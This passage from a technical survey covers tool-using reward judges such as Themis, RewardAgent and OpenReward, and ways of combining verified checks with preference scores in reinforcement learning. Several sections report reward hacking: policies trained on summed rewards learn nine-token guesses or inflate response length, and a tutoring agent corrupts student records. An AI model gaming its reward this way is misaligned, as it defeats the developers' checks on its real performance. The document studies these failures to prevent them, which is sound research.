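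Three human annotators labelled the same pairs. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and agreed with the intended label on 76.83% of the rest. The agent did better, even though it had to choose a winner every time. The annotators were not experts, and an inserted date or name is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

Running code made the largest difference. Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition programming problems and paired a correct solution to each with a failed one by GPT-4. Judges without tools chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the judges favour code that looks like their own. With tools, the ArenaHard judge went from 38% to 72%, and a judge using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 31% to 71%. The problems come with unit tests, and a fixed checker could have used them to identify the correct programs.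 Neither judge was given these tests, so each had to write its own, and each still chose the wrong program in more than a quarter of pairs.

Tools made judges worse on easy programming tasks. GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97% on a set of short functions without tools, and the agent lowered agreement by up to nine points, possibly because the execution step added noise.

The maths results depend on the test. On 483 pairs from the RewardMATH benchmark, the tools raised the simple judge's score from 75.4% to 92.8% and the ArenaHard judge's from 87.9% to 92.6%. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed, the agents reached only about 56%, and the ArenaHard judge without tools scored higher than all of them.

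One of the 116 pairs suggests a reason. Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree that earns him $7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money on it. Both responses divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12. GPT-4o's response stops there, while the reference answer adds that he only breaks even in year 12 and so starts earning in year 13. A Python script would confirm the arithmetic in both responses but would not catch GPT-4o's misreading of the question, and GPT-4o is also the judge.

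Outside these domains, on general chat and safety prompts, the agent used its fallback 73.9% of the time and lost less than two points of agreement. The researchers examined 30 of the pairs that the agent had used tools on and judged wrongly. It had picked an unsuitable tool in nine. For example, it sometimes fact-checked the responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. The ordinary judge was also wrong on 18 of the 30, including some of those nine.

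### How Themis reaches a score

The older, trained version is Themis, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and has seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google search and Wikipedia search. Unlike the evaluation agent, Themis is pointwise.

It reaches a score in five stages. One published example is an answer to a word problem in which Karlee has 60 strawberries and gives 12 to each of two friends. The answer says she has 34 left, but the correct number is 36.

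1. *Thought.* Themis writes that it needs the calculator to verify the working.
2. *Action.* It writes a call to the calculator, with the six equations that appear in the answer.
3. *Observation.* The calculator reports that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34.
4. *Rationale.* Themis writes a summary of what it has found, here that the strawberry count is wrong and so is the final total.
5. *Reward.* An extra layer outputs the score, as in a preference reward model.

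Themis can repeat the first three stages if it needs several tools. A preference reward model computes $r(x,y)$, while Themis computes $r(x,y,c_{1\ldots T})$, where $c_{1\ldots T}$ is the complete record of thoughts, calls, results and rationale, and $T$ is the number of tool calls.

Two kinds of training go on at once, one for writing the record and one for scoring it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}}(t) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}}(t)\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

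The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which teaches the model to score a finished record. The other terms are ordinary next-token losses, which make the model more likely to reproduce the text of the training examples. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}}$ covers the thoughts and the calls, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ covers the summaries. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}}$ trains the model to predict what the tool returned, which is slightly odd because the tool supplies that text when the model is used.

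Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and set $\beta$ and $\omega$ each to 0 or 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would leave only the Bradley–Terry loss, which gives a preference reward model.

This loss has no term that rewards a tool call for being useful. Themis learns to make the calls in its training examples, whether or not they were the best way to check the answer, so how well it uses tools depends heavily on who wrote those examples.

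### How GPT-4 made the training data

GPT-4 wrote most of them. The dataset, called TARA, has 13,604 training pairs and 1,469 test pairs, each with a question, a right answer and a wrong one. Many questions came from public datasets that supply only the right answer, such as grade-school maths problems and real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The researchers gave GPT-4 three jobs:

- Given a question and its right answer, write a wrong answer that is hard to tell apart from it.
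- Given a question and one of the answers, write the thought and the tool call. A person then ran the tool and recorded the result.
- Given everything so far, write the rationale.

They discarded records with an invalid format, more than three rounds of tool use, no relevant tool call, or results the software could not parse. They also made the wrong answers match the right ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure, so that a model could not use these features to tell them apart.

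GPT-4 wrote only some of the wrong answers. For the weather and calendar questions, which came from templates, the researchers altered the right answer. For code, they generated programs that failed the tests. The Google search pairs came from an existing dataset in which people had chosen between two answers to questions from Reddit. That dataset is the only one of TARA's sources that supplied both answers and a preference between them.

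### What the accuracy figures measure

Trained on all the tools together, Themis chose the right answer in 93.3% of the test pairs. A preference reward model built from the same Vicuna-7B reached 75.6%. The table breaks the figures down by tool. (The published count for the calendar is 166 pairs, but only 106 fits the published total and averages.)

| Tool | Test pairs | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
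| Translator | 300 | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | 284 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Code interpreter | 189 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Calendar, then weather | 144 | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Google search | 134 | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Calendar | 106 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 1,469 | 75.6 | 93.3 |

Translation accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Themis got about 260 more pairs right than the preference reward model, and about 172 of them were translation pairs. Without the translation pairs, the preference reward model would score 86.4% and Themis 93.9%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 17.7. The preference reward model's 33.7% on translation is also below chance. A model that couldn't read the languages should get about half the pairs right, so something in these pairs must have led it to score the wrong answers higher.

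Other rows have the opposite problem, because the model without tools does too well. It could not look up the humidity in Bangalore on a given day in June 2023, yet it picked the right weather report 83.5% of the time. It also got 94.2% on the calculator pairs, or 98.1% when trained on those pairs alone, although language models of this size are poor at arithmetic. The wrong answers could probably be recognised without tools. An altered humidity might be implausible, or the same city and date might have come up in training, and GPT-4's deliberate mistakes may have a recognisable style even though the formats were matched. If so, the test is easier than the task it is meant to represent, and Themis could have used the same clues.

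The Google search row is more interesting than its small size suggests because people chose between two answers that nobody had deliberately made worse. Themis scored 64.9%, below the 72.4% of the reward model without tools. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of sources, particularly Reddit, whose subjects overlap with those of the other tools. When they trained on the search pairs alone, Themis scored 76.1% and the model without tools 65.1%, so search can help with such questions, but with only 134 pairs, a gap of ten points in either direction could easily be luck. The questions also ask for explanations, such as why people still support supply-side economics, and a search result can confirm every sentence of an answer that readers like less.

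Training the model to write rationales and predict observations improved its accuracy. When the researchers removed the rationale loss, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.3%, and when they removed the observation loss, it fell to 90.9%. The largest drop was on questions that need the calendar and then the weather service, where accuracy fell from 99.3% to 68.7% without the rationale loss and to 73.5% without the observation loss. These questions account for about three quarters of the overall fall in the first case and all of it in the second. It makes sense that learning to write a summary helps a model that has two results to combine. The benefit of predicting observations is harder to explain, but the model may have memorised some of the weather, since the templates use a fixed list of cities and dates.

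None of these variants reasons in writing without tools, so they can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of writing out the reasoning. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) later separated the two in *AgentV-RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to check maths solutions by planning which steps to verify, working through them with up to three calls to Python, and then giving a verdict. The model does this twice, once forward from the premises and once back from the conclusion. They excluded tool results from the loss so that the model wouldn't memorise them. In a best-of-128 test, the untrained model picked a correct solution for 72.4% of the MATH500 problems. The step-by-step procedure raised this to 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it. On questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the three figures were 51.9%, 55.1% and 57.4%. Python therefore supplied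 about a quarter of the gain on MATH500 and two fifths on the exam questions. Some of Themis's lead over a model that writes nothing presumably also comes from written reasoning.

### Does Themis follow its tools?

A judge could call a tool, ignore the result and score the response by its style. To find out whether Themis did this, Li and colleagues took answer pairs that it had judged correctly and falsified the tool results. In one pair, about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, the right answer was "Sunny", which matched the weather service's result. They changed that result to "Raining", which made the right answer wrong. Themis's accuracy, measured against the new labels, fell only slightly.

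This is good evidence, and the best in the paper, that the scores depend on the tool results. It also means that Themis will base its scores on a false weather report if the tool returns one. The test covered only pairs that Themis had already got right, and in the published example the model had little basis for rejecting the tool's result. The test doesn't show what happens when a search result contradicts something the model learned in training.

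Themis does cope with some failures. During training, the researchers randomly blanked out 1% of the observations to imitate service outages. In one published example, Themis sent Google an empty query and got back a dictionary definition of the word "none". Themis wrote in its rationale that the result was no help, and it marked the answer down for not addressing the question. But a plausible falsehood is harder to recognise than an empty or irrelevant result.

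### Themis outside its own data

A reward model has to score prompts unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues tested this on 150 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless chat. Themis chose the preferred response in 55.0% of them. With 150 pairs the margin of error is about eight points either way, so this result is compatible with guessing. The preference reward model scored 35.8%, which is so far below chance that it makes a poor baseline. After further training on 500 examples, Themis reached 70.0% and the preference reward model 65.8%, a difference of about six pairs. In a larger experiment, which added 50,000 HH-RLHF examples to the training data, Themis scored 77.6% and the preference reward model 72.3%. This is firmer evidence of an advantage, but not on unfamiliar data, since the training data now included HH-RLHF.

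Two other groups later tested Themis and found that it did about as well as guessing, which gives 50%. Findeis and colleagues got between 48.0% and 49.5% on their datasets. They warn that their setup may have been at fault, and that Themis's code tool expects unit tests with every question, which ordinary preference data don't include. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) got similar results on three public benchmarks, with 52.0% on RewardBench, 50.2% on RM-Bench and 51.1% on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, Themis scored 82.7% on easy chat pairs but only 37.1% on reasoning, the category that includes maths and code, where its tools ought to have helped most. A bug could explain one group's results, but since two groups independently found near-chance accuracy, Themis probably learned to judge little besides TARA.

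### Training a policy on the scores

In the original experiments, the researchers also used Themis as the reward model for PPO. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on a fifth of the TARA data, then trained it with PPO on another two fifths, once with scores from Themis and once with scores from the preference reward model.

People then compared the two policies' answers to 200 test prompts in four domains. They preferred the Themis policy in every domain, with the clearest gains in factual questions and arithmetic. In one example, the task is to find a car's mileage after a trip, given that it starts at 1,728 miles and burns 40 gallons at 30 miles per gallon. The Themis policy adds 1,200 miles and gets 2,928. The other policy also calculates the 1,200 miles, but then divides by 30 unnecessarily, makes an error in the division, and ends at 2,128.

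The size of the advantage is less clear. Li and colleagues describe it once as an average win rate of 32%, which would leave 68% for ties and losses, and once as +32%, which sounds like a margin. Either way, the result is encouraging because it concerns the trained policy and not just the judge. But it covers a small number of prompts in areas where Themis had a suitable tool and matching training examples.

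They also report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_N$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Vicuna-7B's perplexity started at 11.19. It fell to 8.14 with fine-tuning, 8.10 with PPO using the preference reward model, and 7.88 with PPO using Themis.

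Perplexity is a poor measure of alignment, although lower perplexity is better for a model whose job is to predict text. In the car problem, "2128" and "2928" differ by at most one token, and a policy could predict everything around the number perfectly and still get the number wrong. It could also give a correct and helpful answer in words that the reference text doesn't use. Both PPO runs also included a separate loss for predicting text, which tends to lower perplexity whatever the reward. The 0.22 gap in perplexity between the runs is therefore very weak evidence of which reward model was better, and the argument has to rely on the human comparison.

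### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning

Themis and the evaluation agent differ in too many ways for their scores to show which method is better. *AgentV-RL* offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same small model at each stage of training. Prompting the model to follow the step-by-step procedure with Python improved best-of-n accuracy by up to 2.6 points on the entrance exam questions. Fine-tuning on 15,000 recorded checks improved accuracy further, and reinforcement learning improved it again.

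Large models also gain from prompting, but perhaps less than expected. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of long answers about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. These answers run to about 600 tokens, while TARA's average about 49. The same language model wrote both answers in each pair, the better one with access to a source document and the worse one without.

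| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.1 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | 58.3 | 63.2 |
| RM-R1 (7B), trained on similar pairs | 68.0 | – |
| OpenReward (7B), trained on similar pairs | – | 91.3 |

OpenReward, a trained 7-billion-parameter judge, beat all four of the large models by a wide margin, but some of that margin may not have come from using tools. RM-R1, a judge that reasons without tools, scored 54.2% before it trained on these pairs and 68.0% afterwards, more than any of the large models with tools. It evidently learned to recognise something about answers written with a document at hand, such as how specific they are, and OpenReward could have learned the same thing. As with Themis, most of the advantage didn't carry over to other data. On two public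 benchmarks that it hadn't trained for, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, and RRM, a reasoning judge without tools, averaged 78.1%.

OpenReward was trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Hu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on recorded examples ties a judge to fixed sequences of tool calls, so it generalises badly. Themis's results outside TARA fit that argument, but TARA's artificial wrong answers would explain them equally well.

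The choice depends largely on what the judge is for. A prompted judge is usually better for labeling preference pairs before training. It needs no training data, and it returns a choice between two responses, which is all a label requires. A developer can add a tool by writing a few questions and a prompt. The judge also improves whenever a better model comes out. The published results come from models that are now well behind the best, and Findeis and colleagues expected freer designs to become workable with stronger models. They recommend trying a better prompt before adding tools, and their factual test supports this.

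A prompted judge is awkward to use as a reward during reinforcement learning because its pairwise choices must be converted into a reward for each rollout, and a large model must run several steps for every comparison. A small fine-tuned judge returns a score directly and needs less compute at that scale, though checking still takes time. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, for example, writes more than three times as much text as the untrained model. But a fine-tuned judge needs training examples that resemble the policy's real mistakes. Its test set must also come from a different source, because accuracy on data from the same source as its training set may only show that it has learned how the wrong answers were made.

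A developer can also combine the two methods by prompting a large model to write the records on which a small one is fine-tuned. TARA did this with GPT-4, but its filters checked only the form of a record, not whether it reached the right conclusion. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from a model that sometimes failed, so the wrong answers were real mistakes. They kept a recorded check only if its verdict matched the known answer. This removes checks with wrong verdicts, though a check can still reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

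## Combining verified checks with a preference score

A response can have the highest preference score in its group and still cite a page that doesn't support its claim. A tool-using judge can find the bad citation, but training needs a single reward for each rollout, so the developer has to decide how much a failed check should lower that reward.

A weighted sum adds the check result to the preference score, so a high preference score can make up for a failed check. A gate gives no reward unless the check passes, however high the preference score is. Some developers split the prompts instead, using only verified checks to reward answers to maths problems and only preference scores to reward responses to open-ended requests.

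### RewardAgent, a weighted sum

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe RewardAgent, a system from Tsinghua University that adds checks to an ordinary preference reward model. Its reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the score from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model. The term $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks the system runs for this prompt. The researchers set $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.

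There are two checks, one for facts and one for explicit constraints. A language model, called the router, chooses which checks to use after reading the prompt and a short description of each check and when to use it.

The factuality checker takes a pair of responses and checks only the claims on which they differ, because checking every claim in both would take many searches. A language model lists the differences, writes queries that would settle them, gathers evidence from Google or from its own knowledge, and gives each response a 0 or a 1. If two answers agree on the height of the Eiffel Tower but one says it opened in 1889 and the other says 1899, only the date needs a query. The checker therefore never examines a mistake that both responses make.

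The constraint checker checks requirements such as length, format and keywords. A language model extracts these constraints from the prompt and writes a Python script for each one. The script returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites the code, but this doesn't fix scripts that run and test the wrong thing. The final score is the average over the constraints, so a response that meets two out of three gets 0.67.

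Peng and colleagues tested the system on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench, and IFBench, their own set of 444 response pairs in which one response meets every constraint and the other misses at least one. ArmoRM alone scored 56.5 overall, while the full system, with GPT-4o mini as its language model, scored 72.5. To find out how much the checkers contributed, the researchers replaced each one with a single step in which GPT-4o mini scores the response directly.

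| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Direct score instead of the factuality checker | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Direct score instead of the constraint checker | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Direct scores instead of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Full system, always given the right checker | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Each checker helps most on the benchmark it suits. Adding GPT-4o mini's direct judgment to ArmoRM's score helps little by comparison, so the improvement comes from how the checkers work and not just from having a second model.

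However, the factuality checker in this table takes its evidence from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge and doesn't look anything up, so its result isn't a verified reward. The 19-point gain on RM-Bench therefore shows the value of comparing two responses claim by claim. When the researchers gave the checker Google search instead, the overall score fell to 70.3, mainly because the JudgeBench score fell from 68.2 to 60.7. They suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text. In a version built on the weaker Llama 3 8B, search raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9 to 55.2, but the overall score fell from 63.2 to 62.5.

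The last row of the table shows how much the router loses by choosing the wrong checks. The loss is two to four points with GPT-4o mini but far larger with Llama 3 8B. The Llama version scored 52.9 on JudgeBench when it did its own routing and 73.1 when the researchers chose the checker. The small model was evidently much better at comparing facts than at recognising when a prompt required a factual comparison.

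Peng and colleagues then used the Llama version to label preference pairs for DPO. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter policy, wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. In the table, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA test factual accuracy, and IFEval and CELLO test how well a model follows instructions with constraints.

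| Source of the labels | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's labels made the policy worse at trivia, but training on RewardAgent's labels did not. The two policies scored about the same on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, so the checks did not visibly hurt performance there. RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the responses came from other language models instead of the policy. In that setting, its labels led to a higher score on TriviaQA (55.1 against 52.5) but slightly lower scores on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

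### Why the scale of each score matters

Setting every weight to 1 looks neutral, but the influence of each part also depends on how widely its scores vary.

The problem doesn't arise with a single reward. Suppose a developer replaces every reward $r_i$ in a GRPO group with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $a \bar r + b$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_r$ becomes $a \sigma_r$, so the new advantage is

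$$A_i' = \frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a\,\sigma_r} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} = A_i$$

Any shift or positive rescaling cancels. Now let the reward be a sum, $R_i = s_i + w v_i$, where $s_i$ is a preference score, $v_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $w$ is the weight of the check. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - \bar s) + w\,(v_i - \bar v)}{\mathrm{std}(s + w v)}$$

Multiplying the whole sum by 10 still changes nothing, but multiplying only the preference scores by 10 makes the first term ten times as large and leaves the second unchanged. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, makes the general point that the parts of a summed reward with the highest variance can dominate the advantage.

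A passing response gets a higher reward than a failing one only if

$$w > s_{\text{fail}} - s_{\text{pass}}$$

For every response that passes the check to outscore every response that fails it, in every group, the check's weight $w$ has to exceed the largest possible gap between two preference scores. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when preference scores lie between 0 and 1, the check needs more than half of the total weight. A Bradley–Terry score has no upper or lower limit, so no fixed weight is always enough.

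The Bradley–Terry model at least gives the weight $w$ a meaning, because it converts a gap between scores into a probability. With $w = 1$, a failing response still gets the higher combined score if more than 73% of people would choose it over the passing one. With $w = 3$, the threshold rises to 95%. The people who choose the failing response may not have noticed that it fails.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function with an explanation, and the check is a set of unit tests. The preference scores are invented. The last three columns give each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

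| Response | Preference score | Tests | Sum, $w=1$ | Sum, $w=4$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lovely explanation, code has a bug | 4 | 0 | 4 (+1.34) | 4 (0.00) | 0 (−0.90) |
| B: code works, decent explanation | 2 | 1 | 3 (+0.45) | 6 (+1.07) | 2 (+1.51) |
| C: code works, one-line explanation | 1 | 1 | 2 (−0.45) | 5 (+0.53) | 1 (+0.30) |
| D: code has a bug, one-line explanation | 1 | 0 | 1 (−1.34) | 1 (−1.60) | 0 (−0.90) |

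With a weight of 1, training encourages the buggy response A most and discourages C, whose code works. A weight of 4 is larger than the biggest gap between the preference scores, so both working responses score highest, but the update neither encourages nor discourages A. The gate penalizes A as much as D.

Suppose the developer switches to a preference reward model that gives the same ranking but spreads its scores a tenth as widely: 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the weight still at 1 and the tests unchanged, A's advantage drops from +1.34 to −0.65 and C's rises from −0.45 to +0.86. Training would now discourage A and encourage C, the reverse of before.

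When all four responses fail, $v_i$ equals $\bar v$ and the check adds nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. The update then depends only on the preference scores, and the policy learns to favor the failed responses with the highest preference scores. On hard prompts this may happen in most groups.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a reward for a correct answer, weighted 0.9, and a reward for a response under 200 tokens, weighted 0.1. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and one is short, the short one gets 0.1 and the rest get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the short response, though wrong, gets an advantage of about +2.6, the same as if its reward were 1.

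Training on correctness alone produced a policy that solved 63.4% of test problems at least once in four attempts. Training on the weighted sum reduced this to 21.3%, and the average response was nine tokens long, just enough to state a guess. This is an extreme case because a short response is much easier to produce than one that people like, but a high preference score can offset a wrong answer in the same way.

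### What a gate changes

Li and colleagues replaced the sum with a gate. Let $v$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be the second reward, between 0 and 1. The gated reward is

$$R = v \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda u}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. The policy trained with this reward solved 58.1% of the problems, and its responses averaged 175 tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy was about five percentage points lower and responses were 44% shorter, down from an average of 310 tokens.

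Giving correct answers some reward even when $u$ is 0 matters. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the policy again ended up making nine-token guesses. Before training, only 0.3% of its responses had met both conditions, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to earn the reward.

The gate in the worked example multiplies the preference score by the test result, which works only because every preference score there is positive. A Bradley–Terry model could fit its data equally well with all four scores 5 lower. The passing responses B and C would then get −3 and −4, below the 0 that the failing ones would still get. A developer can avoid this by converting the score to a number between 0 and 1, for example with the function $\sigma$, and then using the result as $u$ in the formula above.

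A gate also weakens the second reward, because that reward then applies only to responses that pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GDPO* while training DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the policy went over the limit. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. If a preference score replaced the length reward, the equivalent effect would be correct answers that people like less.

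If every response in a group fails the gate, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy. That is better than learning from the failed response with the highest preference score, but it wastes the rollouts and any tool calls made to check them. Adding requirements to the gate makes this more common. If a response has a 60% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has an 8% chance of passing them all, and 52% of groups of eight will contain no passing response.

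*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) sets out the alternatives to requiring every pass. A reward equal to the share of checks passed gives credit for partial success, but it gives the same score to a response that fails only on a heading and one that fails only on the facts. Weighting the checks differently fixes this, but again raises the question of how much passing one check should make up for failing another. It therefore makes sense to gate only on requirements whose failure would make the whole response useless or harmful.

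The gate also depends heavily on the check being correct. If a judge wrongly fails a good response, the gate removes the entire reward, whereas in a sum the preference score would partly offset the error.

### Normalising or ranking instead of adding

To address mismatched scales, Liu and colleagues instead propose computing the GRPO advantage for each reward separately and adding the results. Dividing all the preference scores by 10 then makes no difference. For the four Python responses, this method gives +0.63 for A, +1.00 for B, +0.18 for C and −1.82 for D. The buggy A still scores higher than the working C, because A is further above average on preference than C is. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that separate normalisation still implicitly weights the rewards.

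G3PO, from IBM Research and Dublin City University, always ranks passing responses above failing ones and uses the preference score to order the responses within each set. It then assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. For the four responses, these are +2 for B, +0.67 for C, −0.67 for A and −2 for D.

Pronesti and colleagues compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They used a checker for the pass-or-fail result and, instead of a preference score, a second model's scores for the steps of a solution. The figures are average accuracy across seven maths benchmarks.

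| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 37.4 |
| Sum, equal weights | 37.5 |
| Sum, checker weighted 0.8 | 39.5 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 37.6 |
| Passes ranked first | 42.1 |

Ranking did better than the best of the three weightings on every benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the average lead of 2.6 points is fairly convincing. With equal weights, the second score added almost nothing.

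Ranking works poorly when no response in a group passes. A gate ignores such a group, but G3PO ranks it by the second score and gives the top response +2, however bad it is. Ranking also didn't stop the policy from over-optimizing the second score. When training ran three times as long, responses nearly doubled in length, from 395 to 740 tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. With an equally weighted sum, length more than doubled and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

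### Gates in current systems

Recent systems often require one or two critical checks to pass and give partial credit for the rest. For example, in *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent that keeps a student's course files, practice records and learner profile. In a typical failure, a student asks for help with conditional probability. The agent saves an accurate handout and then logs a learning event, which automatically updates the student's profile even though the student has done no work. A judge that reads only the handout would pass the agent's response.

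Such failures were common. The untrained agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, produced good teaching content in 169 of 180 trials, but 77 of those broke a rule about the records or the order of the work. The reward for a rollout $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = (1 - C(\tau))\,\big[\,0.35\,T(\tau) + 0.35\,P(\tau) + 0.30\,J(\tau)\,\big]$$

$T$ is the share of the required results that the agent achieved, such as saving the right file. $P$ is the share of ordering rules that it followed, such as asking for the student's goal before writing a study plan. A fixed program computes both. $J$ is a judge's score for the teaching. The judge bases it on the saved files and tool results, and has to cite them. $C$ is 1 if the agent did serious damage, such as changing a protected file or raising a mastery score without evidence, and 0 otherwise.

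An agent that teaches perfectly therefore gets a reward of 0 if it also corrupts the student's record. A harmless attempt that scores 0.5 on all three parts gets 0.5. Partial credit makes it less likely that all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward, in which case the policy would learn nothing from them. The system also saves money by running the judge only on rollouts that pass the gate.

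After 250 updates, the success rate, weighted by task type, rose from 51.47% to 80.74%. The teaching content passed as often as before, so nearly all the gain came from handling the records properly. Trials with harmful side effects fell from 84 to 18 out of 180. Wang and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, so the result shows that the whole reward works but not how much the gate contributes.

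The results by task suggest that a gate that penalizes bad edits so heavily could easily teach an agent to make too few edits. On requests for explanations, where the agent should leave the profile alone, success rose from 13 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. On diagnostic feedback, where it should read the student's history and then make the right edit, success stayed at 12 out of 30. Profile updates and scheduling, which also require edits, each fell from six successes in six trials to four, though these numbers are small.

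Argos, a system from Microsoft Research and several universities, combines a gate with a router. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models that reason about images and video. For each sample, a model selects suitable scoring functions based on their descriptions. Argos can check a multiple-choice answer for an exact match, accept a number with up to 5% error, or use a language model to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing. If the policy's reasoning gives an object's coordinates, Argos can use image models to find the object and check whether the coordinates fall on it. A larger language model also estimates how likely the answer is given the reasoning.

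With the weights that the researchers chose, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets

$$R = \frac{1 + R_{\text{spatial}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{reasoning}}}{2.1}$$

where $R_{\text{spatial}}$ is the share of points that land on the right object and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the larger model's estimate. A correct answer therefore gets at least 0.48. The estimate, which is only another model's opinion, can add no more than 0.05.

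In a small experiment with about 1,500 training samples, the full reward beat one based on the answer alone on seven of eight benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 2.0 points. The exception was a test of simple left–right and up–down questions. These modest gains measure the value of the extra scores, but they are little evidence of whether choosing the functions separately for each sample is better than always running the same ones.

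### Separate rewards for separate prompts

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report for a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a split reward system. Prompts with checkable answers get a verified reward. Fixed checkers handle logic, code and explicit instructions, while a model compares maths and science answers with the known solution. In a test over 450 updates, the model-based comparison beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average.

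For open-ended prompts, a pairwise judge compares each response with a fixed reference response to the same prompt. It reasons in text and outputs its confidence that the new response is better, and the system converts this confidence to a Bradley–Terry win rate. Comparing with a reference solves the missing-constant problem, because a win rate of 0.5 always means "as good as the reference". The judge's confidence also includes a penalty for excessive length.

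With this split, each group uses only one kind of reward, so a check and a preference score don't have to share a scale within a group. The balance between them depends on the mix of prompts. In each round, StepFun samples 16 responses to each of 256 reasoning prompts and eight responses to each of 512 preference prompts, which comes to 4,096 rollouts of each kind. A developer who wanted more weight on correctness could increase the number of reasoning rollouts instead of adjusting a coefficient.

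The split has the same weakness as STEP3-VL-10B's two branches, because a response to a mixed request is rewarded for only one part of it. StepFun partly makes up for this on open-ended prompts by giving zero reward to responses that invent citations, make overconfident claims or mix languages, in effect adding a gate to the preference half of the system.

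## Training a judge to use code with reinforcement learning

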